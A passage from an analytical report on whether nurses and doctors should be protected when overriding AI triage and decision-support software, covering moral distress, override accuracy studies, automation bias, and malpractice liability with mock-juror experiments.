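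The findings about bereaved parents are a poor guide to routine overrides. Triage nurses choose this work, train for it and make many such decisions in a shift, and most overrides lead to nothing worse than a wasted bed. The findings are more relevant to the rare override that ends in a death, because training doesn't make such decisions painless. *At the edge of viability*, a study of doctors who treat newborns in Türkiye, reports that the doctors could find it morally burdensome either to continue or to stop treatment that seemed unlikely to help.

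A hospital could reduce this burden by making a colleague available to any nurse who wants to discuss an override. The consultation should be optional, because if nurses needed approval, the woman with indigestion would wait at level 4 until they got it.

### Two ways to be wrong

Many nurses already worry about both following software and rejecting it. Betkus, Banner and colleagues (2026), in *Community Health Nurses’ Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada*, surveyed nurses working in settings such as patients' homes, public health services and community clinics. Of the 202 who answered, 157 (77.7%) were concerned about their professional accountability if they accepted a wrong recommendation from AI, and 149 (73.8%) were concerned about dismissing a correct one. If the same 202 nurses answered both questions, at least 104 had both worries.

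An override right lets these nurses choose which risk to take, but they can't avoid both. The survey question was about professional accountability, which is broader than punishment by an employer, so a nurse might have been thinking of a licensing board, a lawsuit, or having to explain a death to a family. The answers date from 2023, and more than half the nurses rated their understanding of AI as "not good", so many were probably imagining these situations. The survey doesn't show how much distress the worries caused.

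### Triage teams during COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, some doctors and ethicists proposed taking the hardest decisions away from bedside staff. If a hospital ran short of ventilators, a triage team of respected clinicians with no role in the patients' care would decide who got one. Bedside doctors and nurses could still argue for their patients and appeal the team's decisions. In some versions of the plan, the team would also tell the family about the decision, and other staff would disconnect the ventilator.

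An override right is meant to protect clinicians by giving them more control over decisions, whereas a triage team is meant to protect them by giving them less. *Ethical dilemmas due to the Covid-19 pandemic* says that such teams can relieve clinicians of the emotional effects of a painful dilemma, but warns that they can also do harm. Bedside staff who had no part in a decision to stop treatment may be disappointed by the outcome and even take the blame for it. A nurse who was sure the team had chosen wrongly but could not change its decision would meet Jameton's definition of moral distress.

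Nobody knows how well the teams would have protected staff, because many hospitals planned for them but never used them. Many of the clinicians interviewed for *US Clinicians' Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* were relieved that their hospitals were unlikely to need emergency rationing. Ontario and Alberta published rationing plans but never put them into effect. Even so, staff interviewed for *Experiences of Moral Distress in Canadian Intensive Care Unit Professionals* were frightened by the thought of having to carry out triage. *Ethical Dilemmas in Covid-19 Medical Care* notes that there was little evidence that such protocols would achieve their goals.

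Simulations give some idea of what the work would have been like for the teams. *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* (Butler, Webster and colleagues, 2022) covers 41 clinicians and ethicists in Washington State. Each team read short, anonymous summaries of patients' conditions and sorted them into five groups by chance of survival. One doctor thought it useful to have a team away from the bedside because such decisions are very hard to make at the bedside. An ethicist said the choices carried a "very heavy, heavy moral price".

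The teams didn't know how many beds were left. One intensive care doctor said this made the task feel like ordinary prognosis, because somebody else would allocate the beds afterwards. Splitting the work may have made it easier to bear. But another participant felt that judging patients from a fixed set of facts violated a clinician's basic duty to gather all the relevant information. A nurse might feel much the same about triage software if they can see that a patient is grey but have nowhere to enter it.

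In *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice* (2023), Abma, Olthuis and colleagues gave eight Dutch teams the files of fictitious patients and the national rationing rules. If medical criteria couldn't separate the patients, the rules eventually gave priority to younger age groups, then used a lottery. Some teams added their own considerations, partly to avoid choosing by age. People who are given a rule so that they don't have to decide may still want to override it. Abma and colleagues suggest that explaining the reasons for the criteria in training might make teams more willing to follow them.

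In the New York survey, doctors who had received guidelines on allocating beds, ventilators and other resources were about as distressed by their first triage decision as doctors who hadn't, with average scores of 6.0 and 6.2. This is limited evidence, and as Chou and colleagues point out, some guidelines may have arrived after that first decision. Still, it doesn't support the hope that written rules alone will spare clinicians distress.

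Having a separate team decide makes most sense when several patients need the last ventilator and every choice will harm somebody. It makes less sense when the person at the bedside has noticed something the team hasn't, as when the nurse sees that the woman with indigestion is grey and sweating. Taking the decision away would spare the nurse some responsibility but put the woman at risk.

### What a non-retaliation rule can relieve

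A non-retaliation rule that nurses trust can relieve their fear of their employer and the distress of giving in to that fear. Nurses who have never heard of the rule get no relief from it, and in the union's survey many nurses didn't know whether they could override.

A promise not to punish the nurse may not relieve guilt. If the nurse moves the woman to level 2 and a sicker patient dies waiting for the bed, the nurse will still know who made the decision. But the promise may make it easier to admit the mistake and ask for help.

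Even with the rule in place, the patient's family can sue and a licensing board can investigate. A nurse may fear either more than a bad schedule, especially if the hospital's lawyers advise against discussing the case with colleagues.

The rule also doesn't add beds or staff. Shortages were one of the five main causes of moral distress that Palmer and colleagues found among clinicians in the US veterans' health system. The others were visitor restrictions, uncertainty about COVID-19, the risk of catching it, and steps staff had to take in anticipation of a crisis. At the height of the pandemic, 81% of these clinicians reported at least some distress. In the Czech units, the most common cause was having less time with patients. *Moral distress and ethical climate in intensive care medicine during COVID-19* reports that Dutch intensive care staff ranked poor emotional support for patients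 and families highest.

Fear of punishment was not the top cause of moral distress in any of these surveys, and an override right would do little about the causes that were. The surveys took place during a pandemic and weren't about software, so fear may matter more at an ordinary triage desk with a strict manager. Still, protected overrides would probably remove only a modest part of most clinicians' moral distress.

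### A study that could settle the question

No published study seems to have compared distress in clinicians with and without a protected override. Research on AI in nursing is thin in general. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) searched for work published up to September 2026 and included 14 sources, only three of which were primary studies.

A good trial would separate the power to override from protection against punishment. Researchers could recruit 32 emergency departments that use the same triage program, require a charge nurse's approval for overrides, and have no special rule against retaliation. They would assign eight departments at random to each of four groups:

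| | Ordinary employment policy | Protection from retaliation, enforced by an outside body |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge nurse must approve** | 8 departments | 8 departments |
| **Nurse can raise a patient's urgency alone** | 8 departments | 8 departments |

After a year, every department would get both changes. No nurse would lose anything by taking part, and hospitals would have less reason to refuse.

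Thirty-two departments should be enough to detect a fairly small effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in distress, a simple trial needs about 178 nurses on each side. Nurses in the same department share managers and workloads, so their answers tend to be alike, and each one adds less information. With 30 nurses per department and a typical correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' answers, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45, to about 436 nurses, or 15 departments, on each side. The trial would have 16 departments on each side for both comparisons. Testing whether the two changes work better together than separately would take about four times as many departments.

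Within a day of each disagreement with the software, nurses would record what they thought was right, how sure they were, what happened to the patient, and how distressed they were on a scale from 0 to 10. They would also choose the main reason for the distress, such as fear of the employer, fear of a lawsuit, guilt or a shortage of beds. These records should include disagreements in which the nurse gave in, because the program's logs would not show them.

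Asking people soon after a decision matters because their memories of it change. *Context of a neonatal death affects parental perception of end-of-life care* found that French parents' accounts of their own part in a decision could change within months. Parents who said in hospital that they had agreed to the decision were more anxious five months after the death. There was no such link when parents gave their account three months later.

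The long questionnaires on moral distress and moral injury could follow at six and twelve months. The comparison groups are essential because distress can change for reasons unrelated to the policy. For example, Dutch intensive care staff had lower moral distress scores during COVID-19 than a year before it. A hospital that had introduced protected overrides between those two surveys might have wrongly attributed the drop to its policy.

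Researchers would also have to follow nurses who left. In Timișoara, 42% of the nurses with the most alert fatigue said they were likely to leave their jobs within a year, compared with 13% of those with the least. If the most distressed nurses resigned during the trial, the average score of those who remained would improve even if nobody felt better.

The case for protection would be much stronger if distress fell most after disagreements in which nurses were sure of their judgment, and if fewer of them named the employer as the reason. If nurses overrode more often but felt no better, supporters would have to justify the right by its effect on patients. Nurses in the trial who could override alone might also feel more guilt. A hospital could then keep the right and pay for a second nurse to be on call for advice.

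## Whether clinicians' overrides improve decisions

Protecting overrides can be expected to relieve clinicians' moral distress only modestly, so the case for it depends mostly on the effect on patients. An override helps the patient if the clinician is right and the software is wrong, and harms the patient if the reverse is true.

### The condition for a helpful override

A nurse who is less accurate than the software overall can still improve its decisions, because the two agree about most patients. Overrides improve decisions if the nurse is right more often than the software about the patients whose triage level the nurse changes, giving more weight to more harmful errors.

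Suppose a nurse and a triage program assess 1,000 patients and disagree about 100 of them. The nurse is right about 40, the program about 50, and neither about 10. If the nurse overrides the program all 100 times, the department makes 10 fewer correct decisions than if it had followed the program every time. If the nurse overrides only in the 50 clearest cases, and is right in 30 of them, the program in 15, and neither in 5, the department makes 15 more correct decisions than the program would have alone, although the nurse's judgment is no better than before.

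This treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that under-triage does five times as much harm as over-triage (an invented figure). If the nurse wants to raise all 100 patients, each correct override prevents an under-triage, and each mistaken one causes an over-triage. If the nurse wants to lower them, the reverse is true. The table shows the total harm, counting an over-triage as 1 and leaving out cases where neither was right.

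| The nurse overrides | All errors count as 1 | Raising patients, under-triage counts as 5 | Lowering patients, under-triage counts as 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 200 | 40 |
| In the 50 clearest cases | 25 | 65 | 85 |
| In all 100 cases | 50 | 50 | 250 |

The nurse does the least harm by always overriding to raise a patient's priority, even though these overrides are wrong more often than right, and never overriding to lower it. Even in the 50 clearest cases for lowering priority, the harm to the 15 patients who wait too long outweighs the benefit of keeping 30 from taking a bed too early.

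More generally, if under-triage is *w* times as harmful as over-triage, raising the triage level of a group of patients helps when the nurse is right more than 1/*w* times as often as the program, and lowering it helps only when the nurse is right more than *w* times as often. Like the earlier calculation, this one ignores crowding. It also assumes that someone knows the right level, which hospitals often don't, because the level a patient gets affects what happens next.

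### Drug alerts

Researchers have studied overrides of drug alerts for more than 20 years. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which prescribers overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Pharmacists or doctors usually checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and published guidelines. They judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

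How often reviewers approved of overrides varied greatly with the type of alert. They approved of at least 63% of allergy overrides in every study, and a common reason was that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. For drug interaction alerts, the approval rate ranged from 0% to 95%. It was 0% in one intensive care study and 82% in another, which suggests that the alerts or the reviewers' criteria differed a great deal.

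The lowest overall figure comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of warnings about drugs and doses that may be unsafe for patients with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode 78.2% of the 4,120 alerts, and reviewers approved of only 85 of the 289 overrides they sampled. At the other extreme, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, which studied drugs chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts, found that 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. A doctor who ignored all 382 would have been right about 93% of the time. A high override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether doctors are being careless or the alerts are useless.

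Newer studies report lower override rates for some specialised alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes may affect how they process certain painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%), and 845 of those overrides were for patients previously prescribed such a painkiller.

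*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients, reported an override rate of 59.6%. But in 650 of the 742 overrides, doctors said they were overriding the alert to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient first. Most of these doctors were postponing a decision and hadn't yet disagreed with the software.

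Reviewers call an override "appropriate" when they find it reasonable, which doesn't necessarily mean the patient did better because of it. Only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at harm from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. Useless alerts may contribute to this harm. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians who see too many false alerts can start to override by habit and miss the true ones.

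### Automation bias

A drug alert usually appears after a doctor has chosen a drug, but a triage program may give its answer before the nurse has made a judgment, and the nurse may then accept a mistake without noticing it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists were much less accurate when given wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

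The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured trust in supposed AI advice, not the performance of a real product. The result still suggests a limit of the override right. In the example of 1,000 patients, the nurse disagreed with the program 100 times. If the program had shown its answer first, the nurse might have accepted it in some of the 40 cases where the nurse's own judgment was right. The records would then contain no disagreement, and a law protecting overrides would make no difference. A hospital could reduce this problem by having nurses enter their own level before they see the program's, which would take a few seconds per patient.

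*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics in which a statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale. But the test compared whole sets of notes, so it could easily have missed a few doctors who accepted a few serious mistakes.

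Clinicians can also give too much weight to software that agrees with them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who treat an AI recommendation as independent evidence when it draws on facts they already have. Suppose a nurse thinks a patient is urgent because of a fast pulse, and the program rates the patient level 2 because of the same pulse. The nurse may feel much surer even though the rating adds little new evidence.

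### Overrides in emergency triage

Two large studies suggest that nurses' overrides improve on older, rule-based triage programs. Physician's Weekly summarises one from a Canadian emergency department, where nurses changed 19,566 of 229,744 computer-generated triage levels (8.51%), mostly to a more urgent level. Among these changed visits, patients the nurses placed in levels 4 and 5 were less likely to be admitted, need an intensive care consultation or die than patients the computer had placed there. This suggests that the nurses were finding sick patients whom the computer had under-triaged. Doctors may be readier to admit a patient who arrives with a level 2, which could explain part of the difference in admissions but is less likely to explain the difference in deaths.

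*Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examined 45,364 visits by injured children to six emergency departments in Taiwan. Nurses changed only 1,144 of the computer's triage levels (2.52%), and lowered 1,095 of them. Most of the children were under three, and their median heart rate was 150. A toddler's heart may race from an injury or from fear and crying, and a nurse can see which is more likely.

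The nurses seem to have chosen well. Of the 1,144 children, nine went to intensive care and one died. Even if nurses had lowered the triage levels of all ten, that would be fewer than 1% of the children whose levels they lowered. The C-statistic for hospital admission rose from 0.75 to 0.77. It measures how well a ranking separates patients who have an outcome from those who don't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The improvement is small because the nurses changed so few levels. They also had to record a reason, which may have discouraged weaker overrides.

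Machine-learning models are harder to outperform. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) describes a study of 46,912 visits to six emergency departments in New York's Mount Sinai system. Triage nurses predicted whether each patient would be admitted and were right 81.6% of the time. A model trained on 1.8 million earlier visits was right 85.4% of the time, and adding the nurses' predictions didn't improve its accuracy.

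Nurses could make more good overrides than that result seems to suggest. The predictions were yes or no, so whenever a nurse and the model disagreed, one of them was right. If they disagreed on 15% of patients, for example, the model would have been right for roughly 4,400 patients and the nurses for roughly 2,600. The nurses also had to make a prediction for every patient, even when they were unsure. An override can be more informative than a routine prediction because a nurse can save it for cases where the evidence seems strong. The study doesn't show whether nurses could have identified the cases where they were right and the model was wrong.

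Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for the patients about whom doctors know something the software doesn't. They studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut, whom doctors had either admitted or sent home. A standard score estimates their risk from nine facts. Among patients with the same score, the doctors' decisions still generally predicted who would have a bad outcome, so the doctors must have been using information the score missed. But adding the doctors' judgment for every patient didn't significantly reduce the predictions' average error.

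Alur and colleagues then sorted patients into seven groups that simple models couldn't divide any further, and compared rules for deciding which groups to leave to the doctors:

| Rule | Patients with a bad outcome whom it admits | Other patients whom it admits | Decisions made without a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide for all but the highest-risk group | 99.7% | 77.0% | 7.6% |
| Doctors decide for one group only | 97.4% | 53.6% | 86% |

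The second rule avoids many needless admissions but sends home more patients who need care. If the two kinds of patient were equally common, the second rule would be better only if wrongly sending a patient home did less than about ten times the harm of a needless admission. Clinical guidelines call for at least 99% in the first column, so the second rule would not meet them. A stronger model with the full medical record might also detect some of what these doctors noticed.

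Language models vary widely in how accurately they triage patients. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* treated physicians' ratings of children as the correct answers. ChatGPT 4o matched them 76.1% of the time, nurses 53.1% and Grok 3 47.0%. If the physicians were right, always replacing ChatGPT's ratings with the nurses' own would have led to 23 fewer correct decisions per 100 children, and always replacing Grok's would have led to six more. Both models are now well behind the best available, which nurses would probably find harder to improve on.

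Trials that measure what happens to patients are rarer. Levin and colleagues studied three US departments where the median visit became 19 minutes shorter after they adopted the software, and attribute nearly 16 of those minutes to it. Nurses were free to reject the software's recommendations, so this estimate combines the effects of the software and the nurses' decisions and can't show whether the rejections helped.

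*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. At one Istanbul hospital, nurses used an AI-supported system for 6,000 patients and two conventional systems for 6,000 each. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI-supported system than with one of the conventional ones. A confidence interval as narrow as the one reported would normally require several hundred deaths, a surprising number for 23 days in a study that excluded the most unstable patients. Boğa also cautions against firm conclusions about cause, and the result needs to be confirmed elsewhere before anyone relies on it.

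### People and software together

Clinicians often don't know exactly when to override software. If they did, a clinician with software would always do at least as well as either alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reviewed 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

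*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows where the losses come from, using ten datasets, four of them medical, with more than 41,000 human judgments. The AI disagreed with the person's first judgment and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. People who saw the AI's advice switched to it only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong.

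Berger and colleagues propose having a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer settle each disagreement. The table applies their averages to 1,000 cases, including 340 disagreements.

| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI is right (of 210) | Correct when the AI is wrong (of 130) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, without advice | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 71 | 104 | 175 |
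| The AI | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| A second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer | 149 | 61 | 210 |

People who were given the AI's advice rejected it 243 times and were right in only 104 of those cases, so their overrides made decisions worse than following the AI would have. The second person did better than the advised first person but, on these rounded averages, no better than the AI alone. The second person caught 61 of the AI's mistakes, compared with 104 for the advised first person. If a mistake by the AI did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake by a person, it would be better to leave the decision with the advised first person than to call in the second.

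That could easily be true when a nurse wants to raise a patient the program has ranked too low. A second opinion is also slow, and this method would need one for about a third of patients. It suits decisions that can wait, such as reading a skin scan, better than triage at night.

Trials of language models have found the same reluctance to take good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial, published in 2024, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. Later results have been more encouraging. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, another randomised study of GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and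 other work suggests larger benefits when doctors are trained to use AI. The 2026 trial tested an assistant that makes suggestions aloud during a simulated consultation, and found some sign of overreliance.

People working with AI sometimes make better decisions than the AI alone. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answering questions with the help of AI systems got 81.7% right. They would have got about three-quarters right by always picking the best AI for each question. Only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both of the AI answers they saw, so they gained mostly by choosing well between the two. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people reviewing court cases with AI generally did better than either alone and caught most of the AI's mistakes.

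Whether experts improve on an AI's decisions also depends on the measure of success. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. With the AI's help, they usually did no better than the AI alone at identifying individual awakenings, but they often did better on the total counts that doctors use.

Averages also hide large differences between people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to dramatic events. If nurses differ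 as much, a hospital could gain more by teaching them when to override than by changing how often they do it.

### As the software improves

When software improves, it makes fewer of the mistakes that clinicians used to catch, so a smaller share of overrides will be correct. Suppose a new version of the triage program corrects 24 of the 30 errors that the nurse caught in the 50 clearest cases. If the nurse overrides in the remaining cases as before, the nurse is now right in 6 and the program in 15, so a net gain of 15 correct decisions becomes a net loss of 9. But if all the overrides raise a patient's urgency, and under-triage is five times as harmful as over-triage, they still do more good than harm. The 6 correct overrides prevent as much harm as 30 cases of over-triage would cause, and the incorrect ones cause only 15 such cases.

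The software will still fail in some cases because it never receives relevant information, such as the grey skin of the woman with indigestion. It also can't detect that her record contains another patient's blood pressure, or that she has collapsed since the nurse entered her pulse. If such failures affected one patient in 2,000, a department with 150 patients a day would see about 27 a year, and a person at the bedside may be the only one able to notice them.

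Rare failures are also hard to notice. The radiologists in Dratsch's study trusted the suggestions after ten correct ones, and a nurse might see the program get 1,999 patients right before it gets one badly wrong. Hospitals could add a box for "looks grey or sweaty", or a camera, so that the software catches more of these cases itself. That would reduce the need for overrides, but a camera can fail, and no list of boxes covers everything a nurse might notice.

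### Whether protection changes overrides

None of these studies compared clinicians who were protected from retaliation with clinicians who weren't, and possibly no study has. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce*, Shaleah, Biswas and colleagues (2026) found 38 studies of AI in nursing, only two of which were randomised or quasi-experimental.

The closest evidence again concerns bail. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared similar cases in which judges did or didn't receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40%. Albright thinks this may be because judges have less to fear from a mistake when they can point to a recommendation. If clinicians think the same way, those who fear blame would follow the software more often than their own judgment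 supports, and protecting them from retaliation would lead to more overrides.

More overrides could make decisions better or worse. If fear had stopped the nurse from overriding at all, and protection led to overrides in the 50 clearest cases, the department would gain 15 correct decisions. If protection also led the nurse to override in the other 50, where the nurse is right in 10 and the program in 35, the department would lose 25 correct decisions in those cases. But if all of those second 50 overrides raised a patient's urgency, and under-triage were five times as harmful as over-triage, they would still reduce harm overall.

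Fear of retaliation may also stop well-founded overrides. A nurse with strong evidence might keep quiet because a particular supervisor dislikes arguments. Removing that fear would bring back some of the best overrides as well as some poor ones.

The proposed trial of moral distress in 32 emergency departments could also test whether overrides improve decisions. Clinicians who didn't know which departments had protection would judge a sample of overrides and accepted recommendations, using only the information available at the time of each decision. Researchers could then count how often the nurse was right and how often the software was right, separately for patients whose priority nurses raised and those whose priority they lowered.

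## Who is responsible when an override, or a failure to override, harms a patient

A court asks whether the nurse was careless, whereas researchers in such a trial would ask whether the nurse or the software was right. A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused an injury. A claim would therefore generally fail against a nurse who misjudged a patient for good reasons, and also against one who guessed carelessly but was right, because the guess injured no one.

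### Four cases in negligence law

The usual starting point is *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019), which considers eight scenarios that vary in whether the AI recommended standard care, whether it was right, and whether the doctor followed it. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, the paper concluded that doctors would be liable only if they departed from the standard of care and an injury resulted. That happens in two of the eight scenarios, when the doctor rejects correct advice to give standard care and when the doctor follows wrong advice to give nonstandard care. Doctors were therefore legally safest using AI as a "confirmatory tool" for what they already meant to do, which would waste its advice whenever that advice was better than usual practice.

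In triage, the standard of care comes largely from the triage scale and how competent nurses use it. If a woman reporting indigestion is grey and sweating, a nurse who notices this and moves her to level 2 is giving standard care, whatever the software recommends.

The table shows how this reasoning applies to her. The third row uses the version in which the software rates her level 2 because of a fast pulse.

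| The nurse | What happens | Nurse's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct output | Level 4 stands, and she has indigestion | No injury, so no claim |
| Follows wrong output | Level 4 stands, and she dies of a heart attack | Liable if a competent nurse would have raised her level and that would probably have saved her |
| Overrides correct output | The nurse thinks she is anxious and lowers her from 2 to 4, and she dies of a heart attack | Liable on the same test, with a record of the warning as evidence |
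| Overrides wrong output | The nurse raises her from 4 to 2, and doctors find a heart attack | Not liable, even if she dies despite prompt treatment |

When a nurse follows a wrong recommendation from the software, responsibility depends mostly on what the nurse could have noticed. If the woman looked well and her vital signs were normal, a competent nurse might also have chosen level 4. If the nurse saw the grey skin, the software's recommendation is a poor excuse. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports that most legal experts still hold the human professional responsible for the final decision. The California advice-line case fits this view, since the nurse was held partly responsible despite pressure from the employer's policy.

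A nurse who followed a wrong automated recommendation might argue that almost anyone would have trusted it. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists were right only about a fifth of the time when the supposed AI was wrong. If four out of five clinicians would make the same mistake, it is hard to say that a reasonably competent one would have avoided it. The argument might still fail, because courts can find a common practice careless.

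A nurse who overrides correct output takes a greater legal risk by lowering a patient's priority than by raising it. Suppose the woman does have indigestion, the nurse moves her from a correct 4 to a 2, and a man waiting for a bed gets worse. His lawyer would have to show that no competent nurse would have raised her level, and that he would otherwise have had the bed in time. Both would be hard to prove. Fear of lawsuits therefore pushes nurses towards over-triage, as many triage rules do, but without allowing for a full department.

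A nurse who correctly overrides a wrong output is safe from liability, but the hospital may still be liable. If a patient stayed at triage level 4 for half an hour because the charge nurse had to approve the override, the patient's family could argue that the hospital's procedure was negligent.

### How the standard of care may change

There was essentially no case law on medical AI in 2019, so Price and colleagues were making predictions. They expected that doctors would be able to defend a departure from standard care by pointing to AI "well before physicians are held liable for rejecting AI recommendations" (quoted in HealthExec). They also thought AI might eventually become part of the standard of care (MedTech Dive).

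That second change would matter greatly for overrides. The 2026 review describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using a highly accurate tool that would have prevented an error. Once most competent nurses rely on a triage program, a nurse who rejects it may need a better reason than general experience. Clinicians don't seem to think medicine has reached that point. According to Medical Economics (2025), Gerke's team held focus groups with 18 surgeons from the United States and the European Union. The surgeons didn't regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so.

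A more accurate program wouldn't make every override negligent. The standard of care concerns the patient in front of the nurse, and a program that is right 99% of the time may still have no information about that patient's skin. The nurse's best protection is to record, at the time, a specific observation that the software didn't have.

### What mock jurors think

Juries decide many American malpractice trials, and expected verdicts influence settlements. Several experiments suggest that ordinary people give AI advice more weight than Price and colleagues' account of the law would predict.

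In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave US adults one of four versions of a story. A doctor is treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and an AI system recommends either a standard dose of chemotherapy (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor either accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tobia and colleagues analysed 1,356 answers after excluding about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

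In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning less blame.

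| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The first two rows differ, so the standard of care was not the only thing that mattered. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice scored 1.22 points lower than one who gave it on the AI's advice. The gap for the nonstandard dose was also 1.22 points. Giving the standard dose instead of the nonstandard one raised the score by only 0.68 points, so following the AI's advice affected the score almost twice as much as giving standard care.

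The two effects were smaller among US adults in 2023, at 0.42 and 0.29 points. The experiments used different samples, so the difference may not reflect a real change in attitudes, but it is a reason not to rely on the large effect from 2020.

Tacconelli and colleagues report that when the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting its advice were "statistically equivalent" in all three groups. Their test counted differences of up to half a standard deviation, roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points on this scale, as equivalent. That margin is larger than most of the gaps in the newer results, so the equivalence result doesn't show that jurors would treat the two doctors alike.

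In the other major experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to judge a lawsuit over a radiologist's missed diagnosis of a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows roughly what share sided with the patient.

| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
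| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| As above, but participants also learned how often the AI's findings are false alarms | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist looked worse after rejecting a correct AI warning than after working without AI, and making the same mistake as the AI gave little or no protection. Information about false alarms removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case, but its effect in the cancer case was small enough to be due to chance. A hospital that measures and publishes its software's error rates could therefore help clinicians defend reasonable overrides.

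Unlike jurors in a real trial, these participants did not hear opposing experts or deliberate with each other. Participants in the chemotherapy study also judged reasonableness rather than reaching a verdict. Every scenario ended in harm, so the studies do not account for the lawsuits that a good override prevents.

That omission can reverse the practical advice. Suppose nurses disagree with the software about 10,000 patients, and following it would seriously harm 100 of them while overriding it would seriously harm 30. If every injured patient sued, and jurors found against the nurse 50% of the time for following the software and 73% of the time for overriding it, following would lead to 50 adverse verdicts and overriding to about 22. The injury numbers are invented, but Tobia and colleagues make the same general point, that a clinician who is confident the advice will harm the patient should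 reject it, even if jurors tend to favour those who accept it.

### Why protection at work doesn't apply in court

A non-retaliation rule restricts the employer but does not stop an injured patient from suing, because the injury is the same whether or not the hospital was entitled to discipline the nurse.

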